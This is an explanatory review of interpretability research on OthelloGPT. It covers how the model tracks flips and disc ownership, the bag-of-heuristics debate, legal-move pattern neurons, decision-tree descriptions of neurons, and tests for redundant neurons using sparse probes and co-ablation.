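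The model uses information about flips. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the last move flipped a given square, and its F1 score rose from 0.75 after layer 0 to 0.97 after layer 5. They then subtracted the "flipped" direction from the residual stream for a square that the last move had flipped. The model's predictions mostly changed to fit a board without that flip, with 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the subtraction.

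*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* traces how its smaller model computes one flip. Three consecutive moves had put a white, a black and a white disc in a line. Attention in layer 0 supplied the three discs and their colours, and the neurons of layer 1 combined them as a logical AND to represent that the middle disc had turned white.

A capture neuron can work only if the residual stream already contains the pieces' colours before the move, and attention seems to supply them. Hazineh and colleagues found that a large share of OthelloGPT's heads attend only to moves by one of the two players. Singh and colleagues cite Maar (2025) for an account of how such heads carry ownership from move to move, but leave this mechanism out of their own search because it doesn't take the form of a rule.

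"Mine" and "theirs" swap at every move, so attention heads that look back an even number of moves can copy a square's state unchanged, while heads that look back an odd number have to swap the two labels. The result is roughly an average over earlier moves, usually weighted towards recent moves and moves that flipped the square, because a disc keeps the colour of its last flip.

In one game, the residual stream represented D3 as "theirs" before layer 1. Attention changed this to "mine", apparently because the disc there had turned that colour three moves earlier. Neuron L1N1411 then accounted for the last move, which had captured the disc, by changing it back to "theirs".

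This description of attention is only approximate. A simplified version that reads only the "flipped", "mine" and "theirs" directions and the average stream gives the same colour as the real attention output for 82% of occupied squares over 64,000 games, compared with about half for guessing between two colours. The match reaches 97% for some combinations of layer, square and point in the game, so the heads must be doing something more complicated in other cases. An even simpler version that reads only the "flipped" direction matches 77% of the time overall.

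The smaller model copies colours in much the same way. In one position, a feature in its layer-2 attention combined a disc from the same player's previous move, three discs from the opponent's move with their ownership swapped, and the disc the current move had just flipped. Different heads handled the two players' moves.

If attention copies the old colours forward, neurons mainly have to add the new disc, work out which discs it flipped and correct errors in what attention copied, rather than rebuild the board from the list of moves each time.

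### The "bag of heuristics" hypothesis

Lin and colleagues propose that OthelloGPT computes the whole board with a bag of heuristics, adding up many rules like the one about column 4. Each rule concerns a few particular squares and is often right, and the errors mostly cancel. The alternative is an algorithm that can be described briefly, such as a single procedure that can check any line from any square. The rule behind L1N421 isn't such a procedure, since it doesn't carry over to the next column. Lin and colleagues call the bag of heuristics their best guess and don't rule out that the model also contains a briefly describable algorithm.

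One fully traced rule is little evidence about the whole board, and broader surveys of the early layers have produced conflicting results. Singh and colleagues found that short rules describe neurons in layers 5 and 6 better than those in earlier layers, and concluded that layers 0 to 4 build the board in a more distributed way. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found the opposite trend in a six-layer model of six-by-six Othello. Zhang replaced each MLP with a transcoder and tested the transcoder's features instead of the neurons. In layer 0, 58.1% of the features matched a simple rule with an F1 score above 0.99, compared with 1.8% in layer 5.

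Both results could be right if each early rule is simple but spread over several neurons, as the update to C4 is. A transcoder could then represent each rule with one feature. But the two studies also used different models and built their rules from different lists of facts, so comparing them doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

Lin and colleagues also suggest that the model's rare illegal moves may come from positions where the rules fail, but errors can have other causes. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan, although earlier researchers had taken its illegal turns as a sign that it had no coherent map. Most of the illegal turns happened because the directions that represent different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true location was weak,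 the signal for a wrong one could be stronger. Removing this interference cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. OthelloGPT's illegal moves could have a similar cause, and we can't tell from their frequency alone whether they come from interference or faulty rules.

A model can use a bag of heuristics and still represent the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) uses OthelloGPT as an example of a network that has a world model but relies on brittle heuristics for some of its predictions.

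### Could a transformer of this size do otherwise?

The discussion under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* includes an argument that a model like this could hardly work in any other way. Suppose a component in layer 3 worked out exactly which discs each move flips. It would need the exact board before the move, which depends on the flips the same component computed for the previous move. But a layer can read only what earlier layers have written at previous moves, so layer 3 can't use its own earlier results, and the finished board for the previous move becomes available only after the layer that needs it. Whatever attention copies forward to that layer must therefore be unfinished, and a board that is probably right is a natural candidate.

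The same commenter doubts that a general rule would be more efficient than separate rules for separate squares. A program can loop over the board and apply one check at each square, but a transformer has no such loop within a layer, so it would need a copy of the check for every square anyway. Another commenter thinks OthelloGPT could be close to the best that its architecture allows.

A third commenter objects that an exact algorithm can also look like a bag of local rules when it runs in parallel. One example is a circuit that adds two binary numbers in a fixed number of steps. A digit receives a carry if both numbers have a 1 at some lower digit and every digit in between passes the carry on. The circuit checks all these possibilities at once, with a separate AND for each. Someone who examined the ANDs one by one would see only local rules, although a one-sentence recipe generates them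 all. On this view, the question is whether a short recipe could also generate OthelloGPT's rules. L1N421's misfires don't settle this, because parallel circuits can also contain false branches that later steps suppress.

OthelloGPT's depth alone doesn't rule out an exact method for tracking the board. Updating the board one move at a time would take up to 60 steps, but *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that a transformer can simulate T steps of any process with finitely many states using a depth that grows only as log T. The transformer computes the joint effect of each pair of neighbouring steps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. Sixty moves take six rounds, fewer than OthelloGPT's eight layers.

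The general construction is too wide for OthelloGPT. The size of its residual stream grows in proportion to the number of states, and its number of neurons grows with the square of that number. An Othello board has up to 3^64 states, about 3 × 10^30, and OthelloGPT's residual stream has only 512 dimensions. Some processes have a structure that allows a much smaller model. For instance, a walk along a corridor with a wall at each end needs only two layers. The theorem doesn't establish whether the rules of Othello have enough structure for an exact method to fit in a model of OthelloGPT's size.

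The Manhattan model does something between an exact update and a collection of unrelated guesses. It keeps a running estimate of its location, which it reads from several earlier points in the route. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the earlier positions from its activations, it could no longer track its location, but it still could when they erased the earlier moves. The colours that attention copies in OthelloGPT resemble this running estimate, with capture neurons making the updates. However, a location is much simpler than a board, and the Manhattan model has 48 layers.

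Experiments with other model sizes could help distinguish between these possibilities. Lin and colleagues suspect that OthelloGPT is much larger than its task requires, which would give it room to memorise many separate rules. They suggest training smaller models. One commenter proposes training a narrow network on fewer but more varied games, in the hope that it would have to learn a more compact algorithm.

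## Which neurons recognise legal moves, and how many follow simple rules?

Once the residual stream contains the state of every square, OthelloGPT has to compute which moves are legal. A move is legal if at least one board pattern starts on its square, so the task is to check a fixed list of patterns. Nanda suspected that the list was very long. If a neuron for one short diagonal is useful, so are neurons for many similar lines, and the model might have to store them in superposition.

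Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns, about half the number of neurons in a single layer. A pattern is a combination of a starting square, a direction and a number of opposing discs that fits on the board. The corner A0, for example, has 18 patterns, because lines run from it in three directions and each can hold one to six opposing discs. B1, its diagonal neighbour, has 15, and every playable square has between 15 and 18. The total includes 76 patterns that start on the four centre squares, where nobody can play, so 960 patterns can make a move legal.

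### Board-pattern neurons

Lin and colleagues counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded a threshold, and compared its firing with the patterns in 60,000 positions. Because a neuron may respond to several patterns, they scored it against a group of them. A neuron detects a group well if it fires nearly every time any one of the patterns is present (high recall for each pattern) and almost never when none is (high precision for the group).

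Suppose a neuron fires in 100 positions. The diagonal C0, D1, E2 makes C0 legal in 60 of them and the row C0, C1, C2 makes it legal in 50, with both patterns present in 10. Neither pattern occurs in any other position. The neuron has perfect recall for the diagonal alone but a precision of 0.60, so its F1 score is 0.75. Its F1 score is 0.67 for the row alone and 1 for "the diagonal or the row".

By this method, 610 neurons (3.7% of the model's total) have an F1 score above 0.99, which allows about one error for every 50 correct firings. Most are in the second half of the network. They tend to directly increase the logit of the move that their patterns make legal, and ablations suggest that the model uses them.

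Lin and colleagues included only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal, because some neurons have a non-zero activation at every move of every game. Nearly every position contains some pattern, so these neurons would count as near-perfect detectors of the group of all patterns while providing no information about the position.

L5N1393 would not qualify through its diagonal, because its recall is too low. The 610 neurons have the cleanest descriptions, and other neurons may contribute to the same moves in ways that are harder to describe.

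In layers 4 to 6, single-move neurons with F1 scores above 0.99 cover 75.2% of the patterns, where a pattern is covered if it belongs to the group of at least one such neuron. Counting all neurons that score above 0.9 raises the coverage to 90.6%. If these are shares of all 1,036 patterns, the total includes 76 impossible ones, which no neuron can be expected to detect. Of the 960 patterns that can occur, the neurons would cover about 81% at the 0.99 threshold and 98% at the 0.9 threshold.

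However, high coverage doesn't mean that the model has a separate detector for each line. A neuron that fired whenever C0 was legal, regardless of which line made it legal, would cover all 16 of C0's patterns. Sixty such neurons, one for each playable square, would cover every pattern without distinguishing between lines.

### Which groups of patterns can one neuron detect?

Nanda guessed that a single neuron could probably carry out any Boolean operation, such as an AND or an OR, and hoped for a counterexample. Two lines through the same square provide one. Suppose C0 is empty and a neuron should fire if either the diagonal (D1 theirs, E2 mine) or the row (C1 theirs, C2 mine) makes it legal. Here are four possible boards:

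| Board | D1 | E2 | C1 | C2 | Should the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theirs | mine | mine | empty | yes |
| 2 | mine | empty | theirs | mine | yes |
| 3 | theirs | empty | theirs | empty | no |
| 4 | mine | mine | mine | mine | no |

If the neuron reads only the states of these squares, each state adds a fixed amount to its weighted sum. Boards 1 and 2 together contain exactly the same states as boards 3 and 4 together. For instance, D1 is theirs once and mine once in each pair. The sums for boards 1 and 2 must therefore have the same total as the sums for boards 3 and 4. But the first two sums should both be above the threshold and the last two below it, which is impossible. (The argument ignores the rescaling of the stream, which varies a little between positions.)

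Patterns on the same line cause no such conflict. Suppose the neuron has a weight of 3 on "D1 is theirs", 2 on "E2 is mine", 1 on "E2 is theirs" and 1 on "F3 is mine", with a bias of −4.5. With C0 empty, it fires if D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, or if D1 and E2 are theirs and F3 is mine. The sum is above zero only when one of these two patterns is present.

So a neuron with a near-perfect score for patterns on different lines must respond to something besides the states of separate squares. This is most likely evidence that C0 is legal, written by earlier neurons that have already detected one of the patterns. Similarly, L5N1393's match with "C0 is empty" might really be a match with earlier evidence of legality.

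### How the evidence builds up

Lin and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final linear map to the residual stream after each layer to get the logits the model would produce if it stopped there. Starting in the early layers, the logits of legal moves gradually rise and those of illegal moves fall. The model has mostly worked out the board state by around layer 5 and chooses the legal moves mainly in the last two layers, but there is no sharp boundary between the two stages.

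Illegal moves next to an occupied square tend to have higher logits than other illegal moves. Lin and colleagues suspect that the model has learned the rule "a move needs a neighbouring disc", which is necessary but not sufficient for legality. This rule would exclude much of the board early in a game, before the model has computed which player owns each disc.

Cao and colleagues trained linear probes after layer 5 that accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones. The probes also distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without capturing, and playing a move that would be legal if it were the other player's turn. To recognise the last kind, the model must get ownership right, because these moves differ from legal ones only in which pieces are "mine" and which are "theirs".

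Layer 7 also has pattern neurons, but their output weights almost always point strongly away from the move that their patterns make legal, which lowers that move's logit. Lin and colleagues think this happens because training rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves. For example, if a move is legal along three lines, earlier layers might boost its logit three times, and layer 7 would then need to bring it back down to the level of the others.

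### Neurons that follow the move number

Some neurons, which Lin and colleagues call clock neurons, respond to how many moves the players have made and hardly at all to which moves they were. One is L0N18, in the first layer, which fires depending on the phase of the game. These neurons appear to get the move number from the positional encoding, a vector that the model adds to each move's embedding to mark its place in the list, rather than by counting discs.

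The move number is useful because it helps predict which moves are likely to be legal. Nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves, and edge moves are very rare then. Both become more common later, though perhaps not in the last few moves, when the board is nearly full. A clock neuron could therefore raise the logits of corner and edge moves late in the game without checking any lines. The number of legal moves also varies over the game, so clock neurons might instead help set how widely the model spreads its probability. Lin and colleagues had not established how the model uses them.

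Clock neurons fit the "bag of heuristics" picture, since the rule "corners are more likely to be legal late in the game" is useful but often wrong. They also make it harder to count the neurons that follow simple rules, because a method that describes neurons only by the states of squares can't directly express a rule as simple as "fires after move 40".

### Fitting a decision tree to every neuron

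Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that match a list of patterns drawn up in advance. Singh and colleagues wanted a method that would find a neuron's rule without knowing what kind of rule to expect. They used decision trees, which predict a number through a series of yes/no tests. The procedure for each neuron is:

1. Describe every position with 320 yes/no inputs, five for each of the 64 squares: whether it is mine, theirs or empty, whether the last move flipped it, and whether the last move was played there.
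2. Record the neuron's activation in the positions of 6,000 games.
3. Fit a regression tree with a depth of 4. At each branching point, the fitting procedure picks the input that best separates high activations from low ones. After at most four tests, a position reaches one of up to 16 end points, called leaves, and the tree predicts the average activation of the training positions that ended up there.
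4. Keep the paths that lead to high predictions. Write each path as an AND of its conditions, and join the paths with OR.

Singh and colleagues chose 6,000 games based on a trial with simpler trees, which predicted only whether a neuron was on or off. They trained these trees on between 60 and 30,000 games and tested them on 500 others. Training on more than 6,000 games hardly increased the number of neurons with a good description.

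As an invented example, suppose the tree for a neuron like L5N1393 has these five leaves (a dash means that the path doesn't test the input):

| C0 empty? | D1 theirs? | E2 mine? | F3 mine? | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | – | – | −0.1 |
| yes | no | – | – | −0.1 |
| yes | yes | yes | – | 2.0 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 1.2 |
| yes | yes | no | no | 0.0 |

Two leaves have high predictions, so the rule is "(C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine) OR (C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is not mine AND F3 is mine)". An OR of ANDs like this is in disjunctive normal form.

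The first part is the short diagonal. The second is nearly the longer diagonal, in which D1 and E2 are both theirs and F3 is mine, but the path has used its four tests and has none left for whether E2 is theirs or empty. If E2 is theirs in two thirds of the positions on this leaf, with an activation of 1.8, and empty in the rest, with an activation of 0, the tree predicts the average, 1.2. That is wrong for every position on the leaf, even though the neuron follows its rule exactly.

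Singh and colleagues built a searchable index of the rules. A user can enter a pattern and get a list of the neurons whose rules it satisfies, which makes it practical to study all the neurons for one pattern together.

### How many neurons have a good tree?

Singh and colleagues scored each tree by R², the share of the variation in the neuron's activation that the tree predicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean activation)

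A tree's R² is 0 if it always predicts the mean and 1 if its predictions are perfect. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) have a tree with an R² above 0.7. Neurons that implement the rule for legal moves are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, as one would expect, since the model has mostly computed the board state by then. This concentration also agrees with Nanda's impression that neurons in these two layers do similar things.

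These 913 neurons differ from Lin and colleagues' 610 in more than number. A tree can use any of the 320 inputs, so its rule may concern a capture or the last move rather than whether a move is legal. The 913 also had to meet a much lower standard. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 in 500 of 10,000 positions and 0 in the others. A board pattern is present in 360 of the 500 and nowhere else, and the other 140 firings have unrelated causes. A rule that uses only the pattern has an R² of 0.71, which is enough to pass. As a detector of that pattern, the neuron has an F1 score of 0.84, far below 0.99.

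With an R² of 0.7, more than a quarter of a neuron's firings could therefore have a different explanation. The tree's typical error is also over half the standard deviation of the activation (√0.3 ≈ 0.55). The unexplained 30% of the variance could be harmless, for example if the tree correctly predicts when the neuron fires but not exactly how strongly. R² alone doesn't distinguish this from a second function that the tree misses.

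Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, used an even looser standard, counting a neuron as following a capture rule if its average activation was more than 0.17 higher when the rule applied than when it didn't. GELU's minimum is about −0.17, so Maar took this difference as a sign that the neuron was positive when the rule applied and negative otherwise. But a neuron that is usually silent could meet the standard by firing strongly in a tenth of the positions where the rule applied. Most rules matched no neurons or a handful, while some matched a great many, especially in later layers.

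Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures of how well a description fits a neuron, and differences in average activation failed. When Maar's matched neurons failed to reproduce the model's captures on their own, Maar took this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. The matching criterion is at least as plausible an explanation, and Maar acknowledged that it could have been stricter. R² is safer because it is lower when a tree fails to predict firings or predicts firings that don't happen.

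### Comparing trees with other methods

A high R² is more informative if a simpler or different kind of description does worse. Singh and colleagues compared their trees with lasso regression, which predicts the activation as a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights so that most become zero. A weighted sum can't represent an AND of several conditions, because each condition adds the same amount whatever the others are.

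A decision tree and a weighted sum can differ greatly in how well they predict the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds half the time, independently of the others. A tree of depth 3 predicts the activation perfectly, but the best weighted sum has an R² of only 3/7, or about 0.43. If the activation is instead the number of conditions that hold out of eight, a weighted sum predicts it perfectly. A tree of depth 4 can test only four of the eight conditions on any path, so its R² is only 0.5.

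Real neurons fall between these extremes. A tree fits a neuron well if a large negative bias makes it behave much like an AND, while lasso suits one whose sum is usually positive, because it behaves more like a count. A poor tree score can therefore mean that a neuron adds up many small pieces of evidence, which is a simple computation.

The other comparison was with RIPPER, a standard algorithm that learns an ordered list of AND rules. It finds one rule that covers many of the positions where the neuron is on, sets those positions aside and looks for the next. To see which inputs matter most, Singh and colleagues gave each input a weight:

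weight of an input = sum over the rules that contain it of F1 / (length of the rule × rank^0.7)

F1 is the score for predicting when the neuron is on, and rank is the rule's place in the list. An input counts for more in the first rule than in the tenth, and for more in a short rule than in a long one. Inputs were kept if their weights were at least two standard deviations above the average. Inputs were also selected by comparing the neuron's input weights with the probe's directions, which made it possible to check how far different methods select the same board facts.

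Agreement between a decision tree and RIPPER is only modest support for a rule, because both learn from the same positions and activations. If two facts nearly always occur together, both methods may choose the wrong one. Agreement with the input weights is stronger evidence, because the weights are part of the model and don't depend on which facts occur together in the sample. This comparison still depends on the probe, and relying on the probe had led Nanda to a wrong conclusion about emptiness.

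### What a tree of depth 4 can't express

Singh and colleagues note that their trees can miss a neuron that requires five conditions at once. A line with one opposing disc involves three squares and a line with two involves four, but 428 of the 960 possible patterns involve five or more, so a tree can't check those in full. This limitation matters less in practice because long lines occur less often in games than short ones.

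A tree can also be too small to represent an OR of two short patterns. For example, the earlier neuron should fire if C0 is empty and either the diagonal or the row makes C0 a legal move. After finding that C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is not mine, the tree has one test left but needs two, for C1 and C2. Reordering the tests doesn't help, because the outcome can depend on all five squares. Trees could therefore fit some of Lin and colleagues' best pattern neurons only moderately well, if those neurons' groups include patterns on different lines.

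Quantities that vary by degree, such as the move number, are also hard for a tree to track. The tree would have to count the discs on the board, and four tests can only give a rough idea, for example by checking whether a particular corner is still empty. If layer 5 has clock neurons, they may therefore be among its 1,135 neurons without a good tree. Neurons that combine information from different points in the game may also be in that group.

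The neurons without a good tree are thus a mixed group. Zhang fitted trees to sparse features of a smaller model and attributes the limited fit of trees on neurons to superposition. However, Zhang also found that missing inputs limited the fit for more features than overly simple trees did. Giving the trees more inputs could therefore increase the number of neurons with simple rules, without any change to the model.

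### Why a good fit doesn't show a single function

Even a perfect tree wouldn't show that a neuron has only one function, because an OR of ANDs can join unrelated conditions. If a neuron fires for the diagonal from C0 and also whenever the last move was H7, it is polysemantic, but a small tree can describe both cases and its R² may be close to 1. Lin and colleagues' method is stricter because all the patterns in a group must make the same move legal. But it tests only for legality, and a rare second function might cause too few errors to bring the F1 score below 0.99.

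A tree also describes only what makes the neuron fire. Neurons with nearly the same trigger can have different effects, as the neurons that detect flips on G2 do. The layer-7 pattern neurons suppress the moves they detect as legal.

The same gap appears in language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature often miss how the feature affects the model's output. Descriptions based on the output captured these effects better, and combining the two worked best overall. For OthelloGPT, this would mean describing each neuron by both its rule and its effects on the board directions and the logits.

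Turning a tree into a rule also discards information, because the rule keeps only the paths with high activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for very little of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind weaker activations were often very different from those behind the highest. They tested image models, where an activation can reflect degrees of resemblance, so the problem may be milder in a game whose facts are either true or false. The original tree includes the lower activations, so it would be a better guide to them than the rule.

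Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the individual neuron is the right unit to describe. OthelloGPT may spread some computations over groups of neurons or attention heads, and fitting a tree to each neuron could miss patterns that appear only across several neurons. They suggest fitting trees to combinations of neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* similarly reports that interventions on language models suggested individual neurons were not the best unit for explaining causal effects.

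Suppose, for example, that one neuron detects the diagonal that makes C0 legal, another detects the row, and both raise C0's logit. A decision tree would fit each neuron very well, but neither tree would contain the attribute "C0 is legal", which the model would represent only through the two neurons together.

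## Do several neurons represent the same attribute, and how can one tell?

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) leaves the question of how neurons share attributes to future work, which would map what individual neurons contribute to particular attributes of the game and check whether more neurons behave alike. The question is difficult because "several neurons share an attribute" can describe at least four arrangements, and a test that reveals one can miss another completely.

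### Four ways to share an attribute

Two neurons are *duplicates* if they fire in the same positions and write the same thing to the residual stream. For example, both might fire whenever the diagonal C0, D1, E2 makes C0 legal, and then raise C0's logit.

A *partial detector* fires in only some of the cases where the attribute holds. For example, a neuron that detects this diagonal and one that detects the row through C0 are partial detectors of "C0 is legal". Whenever either one fires, C0 is legal, but each misses the positions that only the other detects.

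*Mixed detectors* all fire when the attribute holds, but each also fires at other times, so only their combined activity identifies it. This is superposition at the level of neurons. Suppose neurons P, Q and R all fire when C0 is legal. P also fires after the moves H7 and A4, Q after A4 and F5, and R after H7 and F5. If C0 is never legal after any of these moves, exactly two of the neurons fire after each move, compared with three when C0 is legal. A later layer can recognise the attribute by adding up the activations and checking for the higher total.

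*Backups* matter only when other neurons fail. For example, a layer-6 neuron could fire only when the diagonal is present but C0's logit is still low, so it would not fire if layer-5 neurons had already raised the logit.

### Comparing activations and weights

The simplest test is to correlate two neurons' activations over many positions. Duplicates have a correlation close to 1, but partial detectors can have almost any correlation, depending on the sample. Suppose C0 is legal in 100 of 1,000 positions, with the diagonal present in 60, the row in 50 and both in 10. If each neuron's activation is 1 when its line is present and 0 otherwise, the correlation over all 1,000 positions is 0.14. Over only the 100 positions where C0 is legal, it is −0.82, because one line must be present whenever the other is absent. A correlation near zero is therefore no evidence that two neurons have unrelated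 functions.

The weights help distinguish partial detectors from duplicates. If each toy neuron puts equal weight on its three squares, the diagonal neuron and the row neuron share only "C0 is empty", so the cosine similarity of their input weights is 1/3. Their output weights can still be identical, since both raise C0's logit. One would expect partial detectors to have weakly correlated activations, different inputs and the same output. Duplicates should usually score high on all three comparisons, although the rules of the game can make two neurons fire together even when their inputs come from different squares.

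Two neurons can also fire together and write different things. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, looked for groups of cooperating neurons in language models fine-tuned to rank search results. One of their scores for a pair of neurons is:

score = (1 − |cosine similarity of output weights|) × correlation of activations

A pair of neurons scores 1 if they always fire together and their output weights are orthogonal. Perfect duplicates score 0 because their output weights are parallel. Searching for high scores can therefore find neurons that complement each other, but it would miss duplicates.

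Activations and weights don't help much in identifying backup neurons. A neuron that stays inactive in ordinary games has almost no activation to correlate, and its weights don't show that it would fire if other neurons were missing.

### Probes that may use only a few neurons

A linear probe that reads all 2,048 neurons of a layer can show that an attribute is present, but not how many neurons are needed to recover it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained probes on at most k neurons and measured how the F1 score changed as k fell from 256 to 1. They tested more than 100 attributes of text in seven language models.

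Choosing the best k neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the attribute. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best k of these. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, then repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights and retrained it until k neurons were left.

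The table below gives the best possible F1 scores for "C0 is legal" in the toy examples. Its last row assumes that C0 being legal and the moves H7, A4 and F5 are all equally common.

| Neurons available | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates that each detect every case | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial detectors (diagonal and row) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed detectors (P, Q and R) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

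The score rises with k for both partial and mixed detectors, but precision and recall distinguish them. The diagonal neuron has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.60, while P has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.33. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern as P's in real neurons. The neurons their probes picked out for compound words such as "social security" all had higher recall than precision.

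Three neurons in one layer represent "social security" much as P, Q and R represent "C0 is legal". Each activates on the phrase but usually not when only one of its two words appears. Many unrelated phrases also activate these neurons, some more strongly than "social security" does. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the sum of the three activations almost perfectly separates "social security" from every other word pair they observed.

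They contrast this with the attribute "is an athlete", which a probe with several neurons can detect by combining neurons for different sports, only one of which fires for each athlete. Checking whether the neurons fire together therefore distinguishes a union of narrower attributes from superposition. The check is less decisive in Othello, because two lines can make C0 a legal move at the same time.

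It also fails when neurons represent different parts of an attribute. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer". All three would fire together, though each has a single meaning. Likewise, neurons for "C0 is empty", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine" would jointly identify the diagonal without any superposition. To rule this out, a researcher has to check what else each neuron responds to.

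A flat curve is also ambiguous, because the F1 score is 1.00 at k = 1 whether the layer has one perfect neuron or ten duplicates. The extra copies add no information that the probe can use. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse probes can therefore miss redundant neurons, and suggest removing neurons step by step to find them all. If the score stays at 1.00 after the researcher excludes the chosen neuron and refits the probe, the layer contains at least one more neuron that detects the attribute.

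Lin and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, Maar, and Du and colleagues all scored OthelloGPT's neurons one at a time. This method could find duplicate and partial detectors, but it would miss an attribute represented only by the sum of several neurons that each respond to a mix of attributes.

### Removing two neurons together

Even duplicates that a probe has found may not both matter to the model. Ablation tests this. If effect(A) is how much the model's output suffers when a researcher ablates neuron A, the interaction between A and B is:

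I = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Here are three invented pairs, with the effect measured as the fall in C0's logit:

| Pair | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Both needed | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

In the redundant pair, either neuron can supply nearly all of the signal, so each looks unimportant when tested alone. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* that individual contributions can't reveal overlapping functions. When both neurons are needed, removing either one has as large an effect as removing both, so adding up the separate effects counts the same signal twice.

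Language models provide real examples of redundancy, though among attention heads rather than neurons. When a sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, GPT-2 small can complete it with the other name. Three heads do most of the copying, and researchers have identified several backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the three main heads lowers the model's margin for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the main and backup heads together lowers it by 1.30. The effects of removing each of the eleven heads alone add up to only 0.67, so about half of the joint effect appears only when the heads are removed together.

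Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, extend the calculation to larger groups. They prove that the effect of removing a group equals the sum of the effects of removing each component alone, plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. For a pair, this term is I. Ten neurons form 45 pairs but 1,013 subsets of two or more, so testing every pair leaves 968 possible interactions untested.

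A pairwise test can miss redundancy when the model has more than one spare copy. Suppose any one of three neurons is enough to make C0 legal in the model's prediction. Removing one or two of them changes nothing, so I is 0 for every pair. Only removing all three changes the prediction. Because dropout encourages redundancy, a pairwise test of OthelloGPT could easily miss such a group.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls non-additive effects "the signature of redundancy". The sign matters, however, because two neurons that are both needed are non-additive as well. The measure of the effect matters just as much. Suppose ten moves are legal with equal probability, C0 is one of them, and its logit is 9 above that of the best illegal move. Neurons A and B are exact duplicates, and each adds 5 to C0's logit:

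| Measure of the effect | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in C0's logit | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Fall in C0's probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| C0 ranks below an illegal move (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whether the same two neurons look independent, both necessary or redundant depends on the measure. They look independent in logits, where their contributions add. They both look necessary in probability, where removing one cuts the move C0 from 10% to under 0.1%, so removing the other as well can lower it only slightly more. They look redundant in the ranking, where C0 stays above all the illegal moves if either neuron remains, but falls below one of those moves if both are removed.

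Exact duplicates can have an interaction of zero. Neurons in the same layer don't receive each other's output, so any interaction between them must come from later computation. After layer 7, almost the only computation left is the final rescaling and the linear map to the logits, so duplicates in that layer would have nearly additive effects on the logits. Similarly, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a single component and the rest of the model is zero when the later computation responds linearly to both. They also show that this interaction shrinks when the replacement activation is close to the original. A researcher who replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a very similar board could therefore miss much of the interaction.

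Papers use the terms "synergy" and "redundancy" differently, so comparing their results requires comparing their formulas. Chowdhury and colleagues use a formula that is algebraically the same as I, but they label positive values "synergy" and negative values "redundancy". By their labels, the redundant pair in the first of these two tables is synergistic, and the pair in which both neurons are needed is redundant.

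Dixit and colleagues remove many different combinations of units and give each unit a Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the units could be added to the model. Redundant units therefore still receive credit. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an output of 1, each has a single-ablation effect of 0 but a Shapley value of 0.5. Each would also have a Shapley value of 0.5 if the output required both neurons, or if each independently supplied half of it. The interaction is therefore still needed to show how the neurons work together.

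The same study turns these values into an index of how widely a network spreads a computation. With c_i as the contribution of neuron i and N as the number of neurons, the index is:

p_i = c_i² / (sum of all squared contributions)

D = −(sum of p_i · log p_i) / log N

D is 0 if one neuron makes the entire contribution and 1 if all neurons contribute equally. If 16 of a layer's 2,048 neurons contributed equally to the prediction of C0 and the rest contributed nothing, D would be log 16 / log 2,048, or 0.36. In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, Dixit and colleagues found a higher D for the digit 9 than for the digit 1. In Othello, the same calculation could show whether predictions of some moves are spread over more neurons than others, but it would take a lot of computing time. For a language model with 256 removable units, the analysis took nearly nine days on one graphics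 processor, with only 1,000 sampled orders.

### How many neurons read the same square

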